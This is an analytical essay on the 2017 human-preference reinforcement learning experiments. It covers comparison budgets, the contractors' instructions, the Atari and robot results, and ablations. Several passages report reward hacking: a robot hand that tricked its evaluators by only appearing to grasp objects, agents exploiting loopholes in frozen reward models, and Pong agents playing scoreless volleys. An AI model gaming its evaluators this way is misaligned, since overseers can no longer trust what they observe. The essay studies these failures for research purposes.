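Human comparisons were usually only slightly less effective than synthetic ones. Christiano and colleagues found them to be between half as efficient and equally efficient, depending on the task. At half the efficiency, 700 human comparisons were about as useful as 350 synthetic ones. If the same ratio held for larger numbers of comparisons, a person would have to answer 1,400 questions to match 700 synthetic comparisons, which would take 70 to 117 minutes.

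These estimates are rough. Each synthetic budget was twice the one before, so a human curve could be placed only near the curve for 350 comparisons, near the one for 700, or between them. The human curve also came from a single run, and another seed or contractor could have shifted it.

Some of the shortfall may have come from the instructions. The researchers scored every agent on the true reward, but contractors followed written rules, which could favor a different clip than the reward did even when nobody made a mistake. This may have happened in Reacher, where the instructions rank a clip at a steady middling distance from the target above one that is near for a while and then far. In the standard task, the penalty is proportional to the distance, so a clip spent half at distance 0 and half at distance 2 gets the same total penalty as one spent entirely at distance 1. A synthetic judge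 using that reward would rate the two clips equal, but a judge following the instructions would choose the steady one. If the penalty used squared distance instead, the steady clip would get half the penalty of the other, and both judges would choose it. The paper doesn't give the exact formula, so it isn't clear which case applied.

A difference of this kind apparently helped on Ant, where human comparisons did significantly better than synthetic ones. The authors attribute this to the instruction that "the first priority is for the robot to be standing upright". Speed mattered only if both robots were upright or neither was.

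The true reward also contained a bonus for staying upright, but it was less useful because speed could outweigh it. A robot that has toppled over but is sliding quickly to the right can receive more reward in a clip than one that is standing still, so the synthetic judge would prefer the toppled robot. A contractor following the instructions would always choose the standing one. The rule for robots that weren't upright also helped, since it let judges favor a higher body before the agent could stand. A quarter of the comparisons used clips from an untrained policy, few of which would have shown useful movement to the right.

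The Ant result suggests that a good description of the intermediate steps can help more than additional comparisons. The contractors were applying a rule that the researchers had written, and a program with access to the robot's posture and speed could have applied the same rule. The experiment didn't include such a program, so it doesn't show that people are better judges. An account of the human input for Ant should therefore include the researchers' knowledge that standing comes before running, as well as the 35 to 58 minutes of judging. The result also compares a single human run with an average of five, and "significantly" in the paper doesn't refer to a statistical test.

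The instructions for Hopper and Walker gave a milder form of the same help. They used body height to choose between clips in which the robots moved about equally far. Early in training, when most robots fall over without getting anywhere, this rule lets a judge give a useful answer where distance alone would result in a tie.

Hopper's irregular progress shows that the timing of answers can matter as well as their number. If a contractor stops for a while, the policy continues to train on a reward model fitted to its earlier behavior, and it may reach situations that no stored comparison covers. When the answers resume, the predicted reward can change abruptly. Because Hopper had only one human run, the effect of the schedule could not be separated from the ordinary instability of training on a learned reward.

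## Seven Atari games with 5,500 comparisons

Christiano and colleagues used 5,500 human comparisons for each Atari game, nearly eight times as many as for a robot task. In the robot tasks, the reward model received positions and speeds as numbers. In the Atari games it received only small images of the screen, so it had to learn from the comparisons both what a submarine or a falling ball looks like and which events were good.

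The seven games were BeamRider, Breakout, Enduro, Pong, Q*bert, Seaquest and Space Invaders. DeepMind researchers had used the same set in 2013 to introduce DQN, an algorithm that learns to estimate how much reward each possible action will lead to.

### Keeping the score out of sight

Atari games display the score on the screen, so a reward model could learn to predict the true reward from the score without learning anything else about the game. To prevent this, the researchers covered the score with a black area in all seven games. They also hid the count of enemy ships in BeamRider and the speedometer in Enduro.

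The end of a game can reveal part of the goal, just as the end of an episode does when a robot falls. The researchers therefore didn't tell the agent when it lost a life or when a game ended. The game still restarted, but the agent saw one continuous episode. In every game except Pong, the synthetic judge applied a penalty at the end of an episode, and the agent had to learn about this penalty from comparisons. Pong presumably didn't need one because its score already falls when the agent misses the ball.

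Contractors may have punished dying more often than the synthetic judge did. They were told to treat a clip as "definitely bad" if they saw the agent die or if the clip might contain a frame of it dying, but as average play if the agent was already dead when the clip began. The paper doesn't make clear whether the synthetic penalty applied to every lost life or only to the end of the game.

Each clip lasted 25 timesteps, or 1.7 seconds. Before the policy started training, the reward model went through the initial comparisons 200 times, which made the policy less likely to learn something irreversible from an untrained model. After that, the reward model typically processed one answer for every ten timesteps of play, or about 5 million answers over 50 million timesteps. The average answer therefore passed through the model roughly 900 times, often enough for a network to memorize it easily.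 To reduce this risk, the Atari reward models used dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. They trained only on the latest 3,000 answers.

The runs ended at 50 million timesteps, before the policy's training schedule was complete. The learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the policy, was set to fall to zero at 80 million timesteps. It was still 37.5% of its initial value when the runs ended, so some agents might have continued to improve.

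### The synthetic budgets

The paper's Atari section mistakenly lists the synthetic budgets for the robot tasks, so the Atari budgets must be inferred from other evidence. Two are clear because Ibarz and colleagues list scores from the 2017 experiments for 3,300 and 5,500 comparisons.

There was probably a third, larger budget. "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" reports that agents trained on synthetic comparisons scored 20 on Breakout, "or 50 with enough labels". The 2018 list gives 20 for both 3,300 and 5,500 comparisons, so the score of 50 apparently took more than 5,500. The paper's text doesn't specify how many more.

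### What 3,300 and 5,500 synthetic comparisons achieved

Ibarz and colleagues give rounded 2017 scores for six of the games, leaving out Space Invaders, which they did not use in their own experiments. They don't identify the judge in their list, but the scores must come from synthetic comparisons, because the human runs had only one budget and the human run on Enduro went well. For scale, the table below adds the average scores of an expert game tester whose play they used in 2018.

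| Game | 3,300 comparisons | 5,500 comparisons | Expert tester | Result relative to training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 10,000 | 10,000 | 16,204 | Equal or close |
| Pong | 20 | 20 | −8 | Equal or close |
| Seaquest | 800 | 1,200 | 74,374 | Close in the end, but slower |
| Q*bert | 5,000 | 13,000 | 89,210 | Close in the end, but slower |
| Breakout | 20 | 20 | 38 | Never equal |
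| Space Invaders | not listed | not listed | not listed | Never equal |
| Enduro | 0 | 0 | 641 | Both had difficulty |

In BeamRider and Pong, 3,300 synthetic comparisons were enough to match or nearly match training on the true reward. A game of Pong ends when one side has 21 points, so an average lead of 20 is almost perfect. Another 2,200 comparisons, which a person would have needed between 1 hour 50 minutes and 3 hours to answer, didn't raise the final score in either game. The good result in Pong depended on continued feedback, since agents whose comparisons all came from the start of training sometimes learned to keep the ball in play without scoring.

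The larger budget made the most difference in Q*bert, where the player hops around a pyramid of blocks to change their colors. The score rose by 160% with 67% more comparisons. In Seaquest, a game about a submarine that shoots fish and rescues divers, the score rose by 50%. Christiano and colleagues report that agents in both games eventually performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward, but learned more slowly.

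An agent could come close to the results of true-reward training and still play badly. The expert tester's average on Seaquest was about 60 times the score that agents reached with 5,500 comparisons, and on Q*bert it was almost seven times as high. If those agents were close to the true-reward baseline, then training on the true reward also produced players far weaker than the tester in these two games.

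In Breakout, the player uses a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of blocks. The score was the same with 3,300 and 5,500 comparisons, but unlike in Pong, agents could score higher, reaching 50 "with enough labels". Breakout apparently needed more comparisons than the human run had. Agents in Space Invaders also fell short of the true-reward baseline, although they often got past the first level. "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" doesn't explain why these two games were harder to learn from comparisons.

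The synthetic and true-reward curves each average three runs, and each point averages the reward over about 150,000 consecutive frames. With so few runs, a small difference could easily be due to chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the large increase in Q*bert, but the text doesn't give the scores of individual runs, so readers can't tell whether one unusually good run raised the average.

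### What contractors were told to look for

Besides the general instructions, contractors had a short guide to each game:

| Game | Good | Bad |
|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | Shooting enemy ships | Getting shot (very bad) |
| Breakout | Hitting the ball and breaking blocks | Letting the ball fall off the bottom of the screen |
| Enduro | Passing as many cars as possible | Being passed |
| Pong | Getting the ball past the opponent's paddle | Letting it past one's own paddle |
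| Q*bert | Changing the color of as many blocks as possible | Jumping off the side or running into enemies (very bad) |
| Seaquest | Shooting fish and enemy submarines, picking up divers | Running out of air or getting hit (very bad) |
| Space Invaders | Shooting enemy ships | Getting shot (very bad) |

These guides list the important events but give no exact weights. Suppose the agent shoots two ships and then gets shot in one BeamRider clip, while nothing happens in the other. A contractor might prefer the uneventful clip because the guide calls getting shot "very bad", but could also reasonably decide that two hits make up for one death. A synthetic judge, by contrast, applies the same weights every time.

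Agents can also learn things from the guides that the score conveys poorly. OpenAI published animations of the trained agents with a bar showing a human judge's predicted approval, and reported that the agents had learned to value oxygen in Seaquest. The guide for that game listed running out of air as one of the worst outcomes.

### Human comparisons and the 40% figure

Each game had one run with 5,500 human comparisons. In most games, this run did about as well as, or slightly worse than, training with 5,500 synthetic comparisons. Christiano and colleagues add that human comparisons often performed comparably to 40% fewer synthetic ones, so the human run was often similar to the runs with 3,300 synthetic comparisons. In those cases, a human comparison was worth about 0.6 of a synthetic one, which is within the range of 0.5 to 1 that they gave for the robot tasks.

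The 40% figure is best taken as a rough description of some learning curves. In BeamRider, Breakout and Pong, the rounded final scores were the same with 3,300 synthetic comparisons as with 5,500, so only the speed of learning could show which budget a human run matched. Q*bert and Enduro don't support the estimate either, because the human run did much worse than the synthetic ones in Q*bert and much better in Enduro. That leaves Seaquest and perhaps Space Invaders as games in which final scores could support it. The estimate therefore doesn't mean that a project can generally expect to need 67% more answers from people than from a program.

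### Three possible reasons for the shortfall

The preprint offers three possible explanations for the weaker results with people, which the conference version leaves out.

The first reason is that contractors made mistakes. The reward model allows for 10% of answers being random, which limits the damage from a wrong answer, but each wrong answer still takes the place of a useful one. Mistakes probably don't explain the whole shortfall. Ibarz and colleagues later found that their own judges got 5% to 10% of answers wrong, and that adding this many errors to synthetic answers had only a minor effect in most games.

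The second is that different contractors judged the same run and didn't always agree. If one cares most about survival and another about points, the reward model has to fit a compromise between their answers, even if neither contractor makes a mistake.

The third is the contractors' uneven pace, which could concentrate the comparisons in narrow parts of the game. A run of 50 million timesteps took about a day. On the intended schedule, people would give the last 2,500 answers over roughly the final 18 hours, about one every 27 seconds. But contractors signed up for time slots, and at 3.6 seconds per answer, someone working without a break would make 1,000 comparisons in an hour. If the server supplied enough new clips, those answers would all concern behavior from about 4% of the run, and they would make up a third of the 3,000 answers that the reward model was training on.

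The policy changes during training, so clips from one hour may show the agent repeating a strategy that it later abandons. If nobody is comparing clips when the agent starts doing something new, the reward model has to extrapolate. The authors thought that a better way of collecting answers could reduce both the disagreement between contractors and the unevenness of their pace. If so, part of the shortfall came from how the work was organized and might not recur in another project. The paper doesn't estimate how much each of the three explanations contributed.

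### Q\*bert, Breakout and "failed to work at all"

Human comparisons failed most clearly in Q*bert, where the agent never learned to beat the first level. Christiano and colleagues suggest that short clips of the game can be confusing and hard to evaluate. A human judge has to notice which blocks change color in two 1.7-second clips that usually start with different patterns of blocks, while a program only has to add up points.

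Some evidence from the follow-up supports this explanation. Ibarz and colleagues found that a reward model trained on human comparisons of Q*bert did not capture fine distinctions within short clips, such as whether the agent had covered one tile or two, but its predictions over 1,000 timesteps agreed well with the score. Coarse judgments therefore don't necessarily ruin a reward model, and something else may also have gone wrong in 2017.

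The instructions may have contributed. The stated goal was to change as many colors as possible, with no mention of finishing a level, and contractors were not supposed to give credit for having reached a later one. An agent could satisfy them fairly well by changing many blocks without ever completing the pyramid. This is only a guess, and because there was only one run with human feedback, bad luck is another possibility.

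Leike and two of his co-authors described the results more harshly in DeepMind's announcement, writing that the system "failed to work at all" in a few games, such as Q*bert and Breakout. But the paper reports that, with synthetic comparisons, the system improved substantially on Breakout and came close to the baseline on Q*bert.

The two accounts of Q*bert are compatible if the announcement refers to the human run, since most people would say that an agent that can't finish the first level has failed. The accounts of Breakout are harder to reconcile. With synthetic comparisons, agents scored about half as much as the expert tester, so they had learned something. The text of the paper gives no separate score for the human run. It says results with people were generally similar or slightly worse and names only Q*bert and Enduro as exceptions, which suggests that the human run on Breakout did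 not do much worse than the synthetic ones. The announcement may have meant only that the agent stayed far below one trained on the score.

In Breakout and Q*bert, 5,500 human comparisons were not enough to replace the game score. More comparisons would probably have helped in Breakout, as they did with the synthetic judge. In Q*bert, longer clips or clearer instructions might have helped more than further comparisons of clips that people found confusing.

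### Why people did better in Enduro

Enduro is a racing game in which the player must overtake other cars. An agent that presses buttons at random rarely manages this, so A3C has trouble learning the game even from the true reward. Christiano and colleagues found it correspondingly hard to learn from synthetic comparisons, which are based on the same score, as the zeros in the table show. The difficulty of overtaking may not fully explain this result. According to Ibarz and colleagues, Enduro's points build up continuously in proportion to the car's speed, so a synthetic judge would normally prefer a clip in which the car drove faster, even if it passed nobody. Christiano and colleagues don't explain why that preference wasn't enough for the agents to start learning.

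Human judges tended to reward any progress toward passing cars, so the agent could improve before it had overtaken anyone. Suppose the agent starts to steer around a car just ahead in one clip and drives slightly faster on an empty road in the other. A judge that counts points may choose the faster clip, but a person may choose the one where the agent is closer to overtaking. After people make enough choices like this, the reward model predicts more reward for getting around traffic, and the policy attempts it more often. People can then judge from later clips whether the attempts succeed. With human comparisons, the agent did better than A3C trained on the true reward, and Leike and colleagues called its results superhuman.

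Enduro is also somewhat better evidence than the Ant robot that people can contribute useful shaping themselves. The researchers' instructions for Ant named the helpful intermediate step, standing upright, while those for Enduro mentioned only passing and being passed. The Enduro instructions may still have helped, because telling contractors that being passed was bad gave them a way to rank clips before the agent had passed anyone.

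In Enduro, the human run beat a baseline that was weak in that game. Its results were only comparable to those of DQN trained on the true reward, so another algorithm could learn Enduro from the score alone. Synthetic comparisons could also work, as a DQN agent trained on 6,800 of them in 2018 scored about 1,600.

Human answers may have less of an advantage when the agent doesn't have to discover overtaking by itself. *Uni-RLHF* (2024), a later set of experiments with crowdsourced comparisons, trained Enduro agents on a fixed set of recorded play. It reports average scores of 191.5 with human answers and 189.5 with synthetic ones, using 2,000 comparisons per game. The difference is well within the variation between runs.

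## Three new behaviors with 800 to 1,300 comparisons

The robot tasks and Atari games already had scores, so nobody needed human comparisons to train agents on them. Christiano and colleagues used these tasks and games to test a method ultimately meant for tasks that have no reward function. They then used the same settings to try teaching three behaviors that neither the simulator nor the game rewards.

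| Behavior | Comparisons | What the agent learned | Reported shortcoming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backflips (Hopper) | 900 | Flips backward, lands upright and repeats, "consistently" | None |
| Moving on one leg (Half-Cheetah) | 800 | Moves forward while standing on one leg | None |
| Level driving (Enduro) | About 1,300 | Stays almost exactly even with other moving cars for much of the episode | Gets confused when the background changes |

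The two robot behaviors each took less than an hour of judging.

An untrained Hopper mostly falls over, so the first clips almost certainly didn't contain a backflip. The judge had to pick the clip that came closer to one, which is also how OpenAI described the question. With the usual settings, a quarter of the 900 comparisons, or 225, would have used clips from the untrained Hopper. The paper doesn't explain how the judge ranked them. A judge could have started by preferring any backward rotation, or any high jump, and become stricter later. The contractors' instructions cover the eight standard robot tasks but not the backflip, so anyone repeating the experiment has to make up their own rule for ranking the clips.

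The paper has only two sentences on the one-legged run. The standard Cheetah task already rewards moving forward, so the new goal adds a restriction to an existing one. The judge would sometimes have had to choose between a clip of fast running on two legs and a clip of slower running on one, and the paper doesn't give a rule for that either.

### Driving level in Enduro

The contractors' sheet has a rule for driving level with other cars, which is to avoid both passing them and being passed. An empty road was "OK too", so an agent could avoid bad clips by staying away from traffic, but the trained agent kept pace with moving cars. An Enduro agent trained with an independent reimplementation later learned the same behavior.

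Level driving used 1,300 comparisons, less than a quarter of the 5,500 used for an ordinary Atari game, probably because its run was shorter. It lasted 4 million frames, while the ordinary runs lasted 50 million timesteps. On the schedule for an ordinary game, people would have answered about 1,700 questions after 4 million timesteps. If "frames" means game frames, the run lasted 1 million timesteps, and the schedule gives about 900 questions. The actual number lies between these two estimates, so people probably answered at roughly the usual rate, and the smaller total doesn't show that level driving was easier to teach.

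The short run may also have contributed to the agent's confusion. Enduro's scenery changes with the weather and time of day, and at night other cars appear only as tail lights. If few comparisons showed a particular background, the reward model could have predicted rewards poorly there, but the policy could also have failed to recognize the cars. Christiano and colleagues don't report which network caused the confusion or whether longer training helped.

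Neither laboratory mentioned this problem in its announcement. OpenAI wrote that its agents could be trained to "precisely keep even with other cars", and Leike and colleagues described an agent driving alongside another car.

### How the researchers judged success

Christiano and colleagues explain that they can only evaluate an agent qualitatively when its task has no reward function. They state the goal in words, ask a person how well the agent fulfills it, and publish videos. For the three new behaviors, they report no ratings and don't identify the evaluator.

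The researchers could have taken simple measurements, such as the number of clean landings per minute, the share of time Half-Cheetah kept one foot off the ground, and the share of time the Enduro car stayed within a car's length of another. Without such numbers, readers can't tell whether "consistently" means 80% of backflips or 99%.

The paper also has no baseline for these behaviors and doesn't report how many attempts the researchers made. The number of attempts matters because a video shows only one agent. If a method succeeds on one run in four, five attempts have a 76% chance of producing at least one success. The paper's published reviews discuss its novelty and its results on the standard tasks, but not the new behaviors.

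Video can mislead an evaluator just as it can mislead a judge. OpenAI described a robot hand that learned to trick its evaluators by only appearing to grasp objects. The hand would also have looked successful in a final video from the same camera. This trick wouldn't work for Hopper or Half-Cheetah, which move in a flat plane that the viewer sees from the side. A long video also shows what happens after each movement, while a 1.5-second clip may end before the robot lands. The videos are therefore good evidence that the agents could do roughly what the researchers wanted, but poor evidence of how reliably the method produces such agents.

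### A formula for backflips

There was a possible baseline for backflips, although the paper doesn't include it. OpenAI published the reward formula that its researchers had written by hand:

$$r = b\,(1 + 0.3h + 0.1p + 0.05s)$$

Here b is the speed at which the robot's torso rotates backward, h is the torso's height, and s is its backward speed. The term p is the action at each joint times that joint's turning speed, summed over the three joints. It is positive when the motors mostly push the joints in the direction they are already turning.

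The formula has no term for landing upright. A robot that rolls backward along the floor also earns reward, though less than one that spins in the air. If p and s are zero and the rotation speed is the same, a torso at height 1.25 earns only 28% more than one at 0.25. This may be why the resulting backflip looked less elegant than the one trained on comparisons. OpenAI mentions the difference but doesn't explain it.

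The preprint's introduction says it is "unclear how to hand-engineer a reward function" for the new behaviors, but OpenAI's announcement included a short formula that produced a rough backflip. The conference version by Christiano and colleagues instead calls the behaviors "hard-to-specify", which fits better because a good backflip apparently required something the formula left out.

Gandhi, Oates and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from Observations Using a Single Video Demonstration and Human Feedback*, used OpenAI's formula to score three ways of training Hopper. The first used TRPO to train directly on the formula. The second was the 2017 method, with judges preferring clips that would lead to the most backflips in eight seconds. In the third, their own method, people rated from 1 to 5 how closely the agent's movements matched a video of a backflip.

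| Training | Human answers | Highest score | Backflips in 8 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO on the formula | None | 19,860 | 2 |
| Ratings against a video | 350 | 3,365 | 2 |
| The 2017 method | 350 | 2,064 | 1 |

The score is a poor substitute for counting backflips, because two agents did the same number but one scored almost six times as high. Training with the 2017 method produced half as many backflips as training on the formula, but only about a tenth of the score.

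This is consistent with the result from 900 comparisons. Gandhi and colleagues used only 350, and 200 of those compared clips from a random policy. That left 150 for the agent's later behavior, compared with 675 in the 2017 run if it followed the usual schedule. The experiment does show that a person can teach Hopper at least one backflip with 350 comparisons.

### Who gave the feedback

The authors judged the clips for all three behaviors themselves. Leike and colleagues gave a different impression in DeepMind's announcement, where they wrote that "a non-expert" could provide the half hour of feedback they considered enough for backflips. OpenAI referred only to "a human evaluator".

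The introductions to the two versions of the paper also differ on who gave the feedback. In the preprint, Christiano and colleagues say that a non-expert gave feedback on the standard tasks, and separately report that the new behaviors took about an hour of feedback. In the shorter introduction to the conference version, they merge the two claims, so that feedback from "a non-expert human" is also enough for backflips and driving level with other cars. Later in the same version, they say that they gave the feedback on these behaviors themselves.

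The authors were experts in the method, although one could defend the wording because they weren't gymnasts and recognizing a backflip takes no technical skill. They knew how the reward model learns from the answers. Someone with that knowledge can apply one rule consistently while the agent learns a first step, then move on to the next. A contractor with a two-sentence description might judge each pair on its own, or mark most early pairs as ties because neither clip shows a backflip.

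Contractors did well on several standard robot tasks, so they might have been able to teach a backflip too. The 2017 experiments didn't test this, so the figures of 800 to 1,300 comparisons are evidence only about judges who understand the system.

### What "900 bits of feedback" means

OpenAI wrote that its algorithm "needed 900 bits of feedback" to learn the backflip. Each left-or-right answer takes one bit to store, so 900 answers take up 900 bits. In information theory, though, a bit measures how much uncertainty an answer removes, and 900 answers can contain much less than 900 bits of information.

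If the probability that the judge picks the left clip is p, the average information in a left-or-right answer is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

This reaches its maximum of 1 bit when both answers are equally likely. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, give the same limit for a comparison and add that each one is much less informative than a demonstration of the task. The more predictable the answer, the less it contains:

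| Probability of the likelier answer | Bits per answer | Total for 900 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 900 |
| 80% | 0.72 | 650 |
| 90% | 0.47 | 422 |
| 99% | 0.08 | 73 |

The tie button raises the limit to log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits per answer, if all three answers are equally likely. That would make 1,426 bits for 900 answers. If 10% of answers are ties and the rest split evenly between left and right, the average is 1.37 bits per answer. The "can't tell" answers were discarded, so they add no information.

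Mistakes reduce the information about the goal. If left and right are equally likely and the judge presses the wrong button 5% of the time, each answer contains about 0.71 bits about which clip was better, or about 640 bits for 900 answers.

An unpredictable answer isn't always useful. Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car learning how fast its owner wants it to merge, somewhere between 20 and 30 miles per hour. Asking whether 24.9 or 25.1 is better divides the range in half, but a person can't tell the two speeds apart, so the answer is close to random. It carries nearly one bit of information, but almost none of that information is about the preferred speed.

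The 2017 method partly avoids such questions by choosing pairs of clips on which its three reward models disagree. Suppose the models give probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 that the judge will prefer the left clip. If the models are equally plausible, the overall probability is 0.5, so the answer contains 1 bit of information. On average, 0.65 bits of that is randomness that would remain even if we knew which model was right. The other 0.35 bits help determine which one is. If all three models predict 0.5, the answer still contains 1 bit, but it doesn't help to choose between them.

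Calculating the exact total for the backflip would require the recorded answers and the model's predictions at the time, so it is safer to use Leike and colleagues' description, "around 900 pieces of feedback". The agent also learned from 70 hours of simulated experience, or nearly five minutes per answer.

### Were 900 comparisons necessary?

Neither the paper nor OpenAI's announcement reports a backflip run with fewer than 900 comparisons, so they don't show that the backflip "needed" that many, as OpenAI put it. Later work suggests that 900 was far above the minimum, at least for improved methods.

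*PEBBLE* (2021) reports a Hopper backflip from 50 comparisons, one-eighteenth of the number used in 2017. Its agent first explores without feedback, so that the judge sees more varied behavior from the start. It also reuses its past experience, recalculating the rewards whenever the reward model changes. The 2017 robots trained with TRPO, which learns only from fresh experience and therefore needs more of it. As in 2017, the judges were the researchers and the evidence was video, so it is unclear whether the two backflips were equally reliable.

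A double backflip may be harder for the kind of reward model used in 2017, which scores each of the robot's time steps separately. To reward a second rotation in the same jump, a model may need information from earlier time steps showing that the first has already happened. *Preference Transformer* (2023) describes a reward model that uses earlier time steps, and reports teaching Hopper a double backflip with 300 human comparisons. An agent whose reward model scored each time step separately failed to learn it.

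Kompatscher and colleagues also taught Hopper a double backflip, using three reward networks of the same size as in 2017, so that failure doesn't settle the matter. A reward network that favors height and fast rotation might be enough to produce a second turn, even if it doesn't count turns. The team collected 1,032 preferences in 34 minutes, about one every two seconds. The person gave fewer answers than that, because each answer compared two groups of clips and the software turned it into as many pairs as there were clips in the larger group. With the same interface, they taught Half-Cheetah to stand up and sit from 601 preferences, and a two-legged Walker to do the splits from 616.

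## Which parts of the method the small budgets depended on

The number of comparisons a task needs depends partly on the method that learns from them. Christiano and colleagues tested this with an ablation study, changing one part of their method at a time and training again. They averaged five runs of 700 synthetic comparisons each for the robot tests and three runs of 5,500 each for the Atari tests.

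| Change to the method | Tested on | Result described in the paper's text |
|---|---|---|
| Random pairs of clips instead of disputed ones | Robots and Atari | Better than the usual method on some tasks |
| One reward model instead of three, and random pairs | Robots and Atari | None |
| All comparisons collected at the start | Robots and Atari | Poor, with strange behavior in Pong |
| No L2 regularization (the penalty on large weights) | Robots and Atari | None |
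| Single time steps instead of clips | Robots only | Would need significantly more comparisons |
| Exact clip scores instead of comparisons | Robots and Atari | Much worse on robots, mixed on Atari |

The paper plots learning curves for all six variants but gives no final scores, and its text discusses only Pong by name. Each variant had just one budget per domain, so the tests can show that a change hurt performance, but not how many extra comparisons would have made up for it.

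People answered none of these comparisons, probably because it would have taken too long. If every variant ran on all eight robot tasks and all seven games, the five that learned from comparisons used about 590,000 of them, which would have taken the contractors 490 to 820 hours. Without human answers, the tests can't measure how well a component handles human error. This is especially clear for the allowance for 10% random answers, which Christiano and colleagues list among the modifications that their ablation studies analyze, although none of the six variants removes it.

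### Collecting every comparison at the start

In this variant, all the comparisons came from the start of training, not just the initial batch. The agents performed poorly, although this schedule would have been convenient with human judges, who could have finished a robot task in one sitting.

A reward model trained on the first clips alone learns only to rank random behavior. As the policy changes to get more predicted reward, it reaches situations that no comparison covered, where the model's predictions are guesses that nobody corrects. Christiano and colleagues explain that the reward model captures only part of the true reward, and that maximizing this part can lead to bizarre behavior.

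In Pong, some of these agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score. An untrained agent often misses the ball and rarely gets it past the opponent, so a reward model trained on early clips learns that missing is bad but very little about scoring. A policy can do well under this reward model by returning every ball. These agents played apparently endless volleys that repeated the same sequence of events. The early clips gave the reward model no basis for rating these volleys badly, although they scored no points in the actual game.

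Online feedback would probably have fixed the problem. Once the agent can return the ball, some of its shots get past the opponent, and the judge can prefer clips of those shots to clips of an endless volley. More comparisons at the start would have helped much less, because most of the extra clips would also have shown missed balls. The Pong agents in this variant apparently had 5,000 comparisons, slightly fewer than the other variants. But 3,300 comparisons spread over training were enough for near-perfect play, so the timing of the comparisons mattered more than their number in this game.

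Even a reward model trained on good play can fail once the feedback stops. In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues froze reward models from successful runs and trained new agents on them. In three of nine games, the new agents did much worse than agents with continued feedback, because they found loopholes that raised the predicted reward while lowering the score. So a project can't assume that it can collect 5,500 comparisons once and reuse the reward model for every later agent.

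### Clips and single frames

For the robot tasks, one variant used comparisons between single time steps instead of 1.5-second clips. Each comparison therefore covered 2 time steps instead of 30 to 120, while the number of comparisons stayed the same. Performance was much worse, and Christiano and colleagues write that they would have needed significantly more comparisons to get the same results, though they don't estimate how many. They didn't run this test on Atari, where the reward model needs several consecutive frames as input.

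An answer about a clip is more useful than one about a single time step, partly because a clip is more likely to contain something worth judging. Suppose an Atari agent has an independent 2% chance of scoring at each time step. Two single time steps would both be without points about 96% of the time, and the synthetic judge would declare a tie. Two clips of 25 time steps would both be without points about 36% of the time (0.98⁵⁰). Christiano and colleagues note that ties never made up a large majority of their data because they compared clips rather than individual states.

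A pair of longer clips still gets only one answer, and neighboring frames look much alike, so the fortieth frame adds less than the first. This is consistent with the finding in "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" that longer clips were significantly more helpful per clip and significantly less helpful per frame. The paper doesn't give numbers for this finding.

The best clip length also depends on human time, since very short clips save little of it. If m is the minimum time per question and c is the judging time per second of clip, then for a clip of length L

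$$\text{time per question} \approx \max(m,\ cL)$$

Below a clip length of L = m/c, a longer clip makes the answer more useful and takes no extra time to judge. Above it, doubling the length doubles the judging time but makes the answer less than twice as useful. Answers are therefore most useful per second of human work at the length where judging time starts to grow, and the researchers aimed for that length.

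The robot test probably understates how much worse human feedback would be with single frames instead of clips. The synthetic judge gets the reward for a time step from the simulator, which tracks the robot's speed, but a person looking at a single frame of Cheetah can't tell whether it is running or has stopped. In Atari too, the authors often found longer clips easier to compare because they provide more context.

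Short clips may be less of a disadvantage with other methods. *LEMUR* (2026), which learns from several judges with different objectives, tested segments of 50, 35 and 1 time steps with 300 comparisons per judge. Longer segments improved performance, but the method still worked with the shorter ones.

### Comparisons and exact scores

In another variant, the synthetic judge gave the exact total of true reward in a clip. The reward model then learned to predict that number, with the squared error as its loss:

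$$\text{loss} = \sum \left(R_{\text{predicted}} - R_{\text{true}}\right)^2$$

On the robot tasks, comparisons worked much better than exact scores, even though scores should be more informative, since anyone who knows the scores of two clips also knows which is higher. Christiano and colleagues think comparisons worked better because the size of the rewards varies a lot, which makes the exact numbers hard to fit.

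Suppose a clip of a fast robot has a total reward of 100 and a clip of a slow one has 2. Predicting 90 for the fast robot adds 100 to the loss, while predicting 1 for the slow one adds only 1, even though that prediction is off by half. Training will therefore mostly correct errors on clips with large totals. This can leave the reward model inaccurate for slow movement, which is what the policy has to improve on first. With comparisons, a single clear answer adds at most about 3 to the loss, however large the rewards are.

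On Atari, the researchers avoided most of this problem by clipping each reward to between −1 and 1. A hit worth 10 points and a hit worth 200 then count the same, so the reward model effectively had to predict only whether something good, bad or neutral had happened. Comparisons and exact scores still gave significantly different results, but neither was consistently better. Clipping wouldn't work for the robots, because a reward that only indicates whether a robot is moving forward doesn't favor running faster.

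The paper doesn't specify whether one label in this variant was a score for one clip or for both clips in a pair. If it was for one clip, the reward model was trained on half as many clips as with comparisons, which would account for some of the difference.

The 2017 experiments used comparisons mainly because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores, especially for the robot tasks and for new behaviors such as the backflip. The test also leaves out this advantage, because a program has no difficulty giving consistent scores. It therefore made scores look better than they would have with human feedback. Human ratings can still work, though, as they did in the later backflip experiment by Gandhi and colleagues.

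### Disputed pairs, three reward models and regularization

Clarke (2019) reports in *Active Reward Modelling for Agent Alignment* that, in the 2017 experiments, choosing the pairs on which the reward models disagreed most helped on some tasks, made no significant difference on others and hurt on the rest.

Clarke tested seven possible explanations with a synthetic judge. On CartPole, where a cart must balance a pole, none of four selection rules was significantly better than random choice. The task needed only about 30 comparisons, and Clarke suspects that disagreement between reward models is a poor guide after so few answers. *RENEW* (2026), which trains models of an environment from preferences, offers a related explanation for its own results. A model trained from scratch is about equally uncertain everywhere, so choosing the most uncertain cases helps little.

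In Clarke's CartPole experiments, picking ten pairs at a time also worked worse than picking one, updating the reward model and then picking the next. If the reward models disagree about crouching, all ten pairs may show a crouch, and after the first answer the other nine add little. According to Clarke, the 2017 method chose up to 500 pairs at a time.

Selection did help in a small grid world where the agent had to reach a goal next to a cell of lava. About 95% of clips from a random agent contained no reward, so choosing clips at random wasted most of the comparisons. Clarke concludes that selection is useful if the reward takes many comparisons to learn and informative clips are uncommon, but not so rare that the software never finds any. They may be too rare in Enduro, because if the agent almost never passes a car, even a large set of candidate pairs will contain few clips of it doing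 so.

Better rules for selecting clips may also exist. *SENIOR* (2025) reports that its own rule improved learning on six robot tasks, both alone and with a new exploration method.

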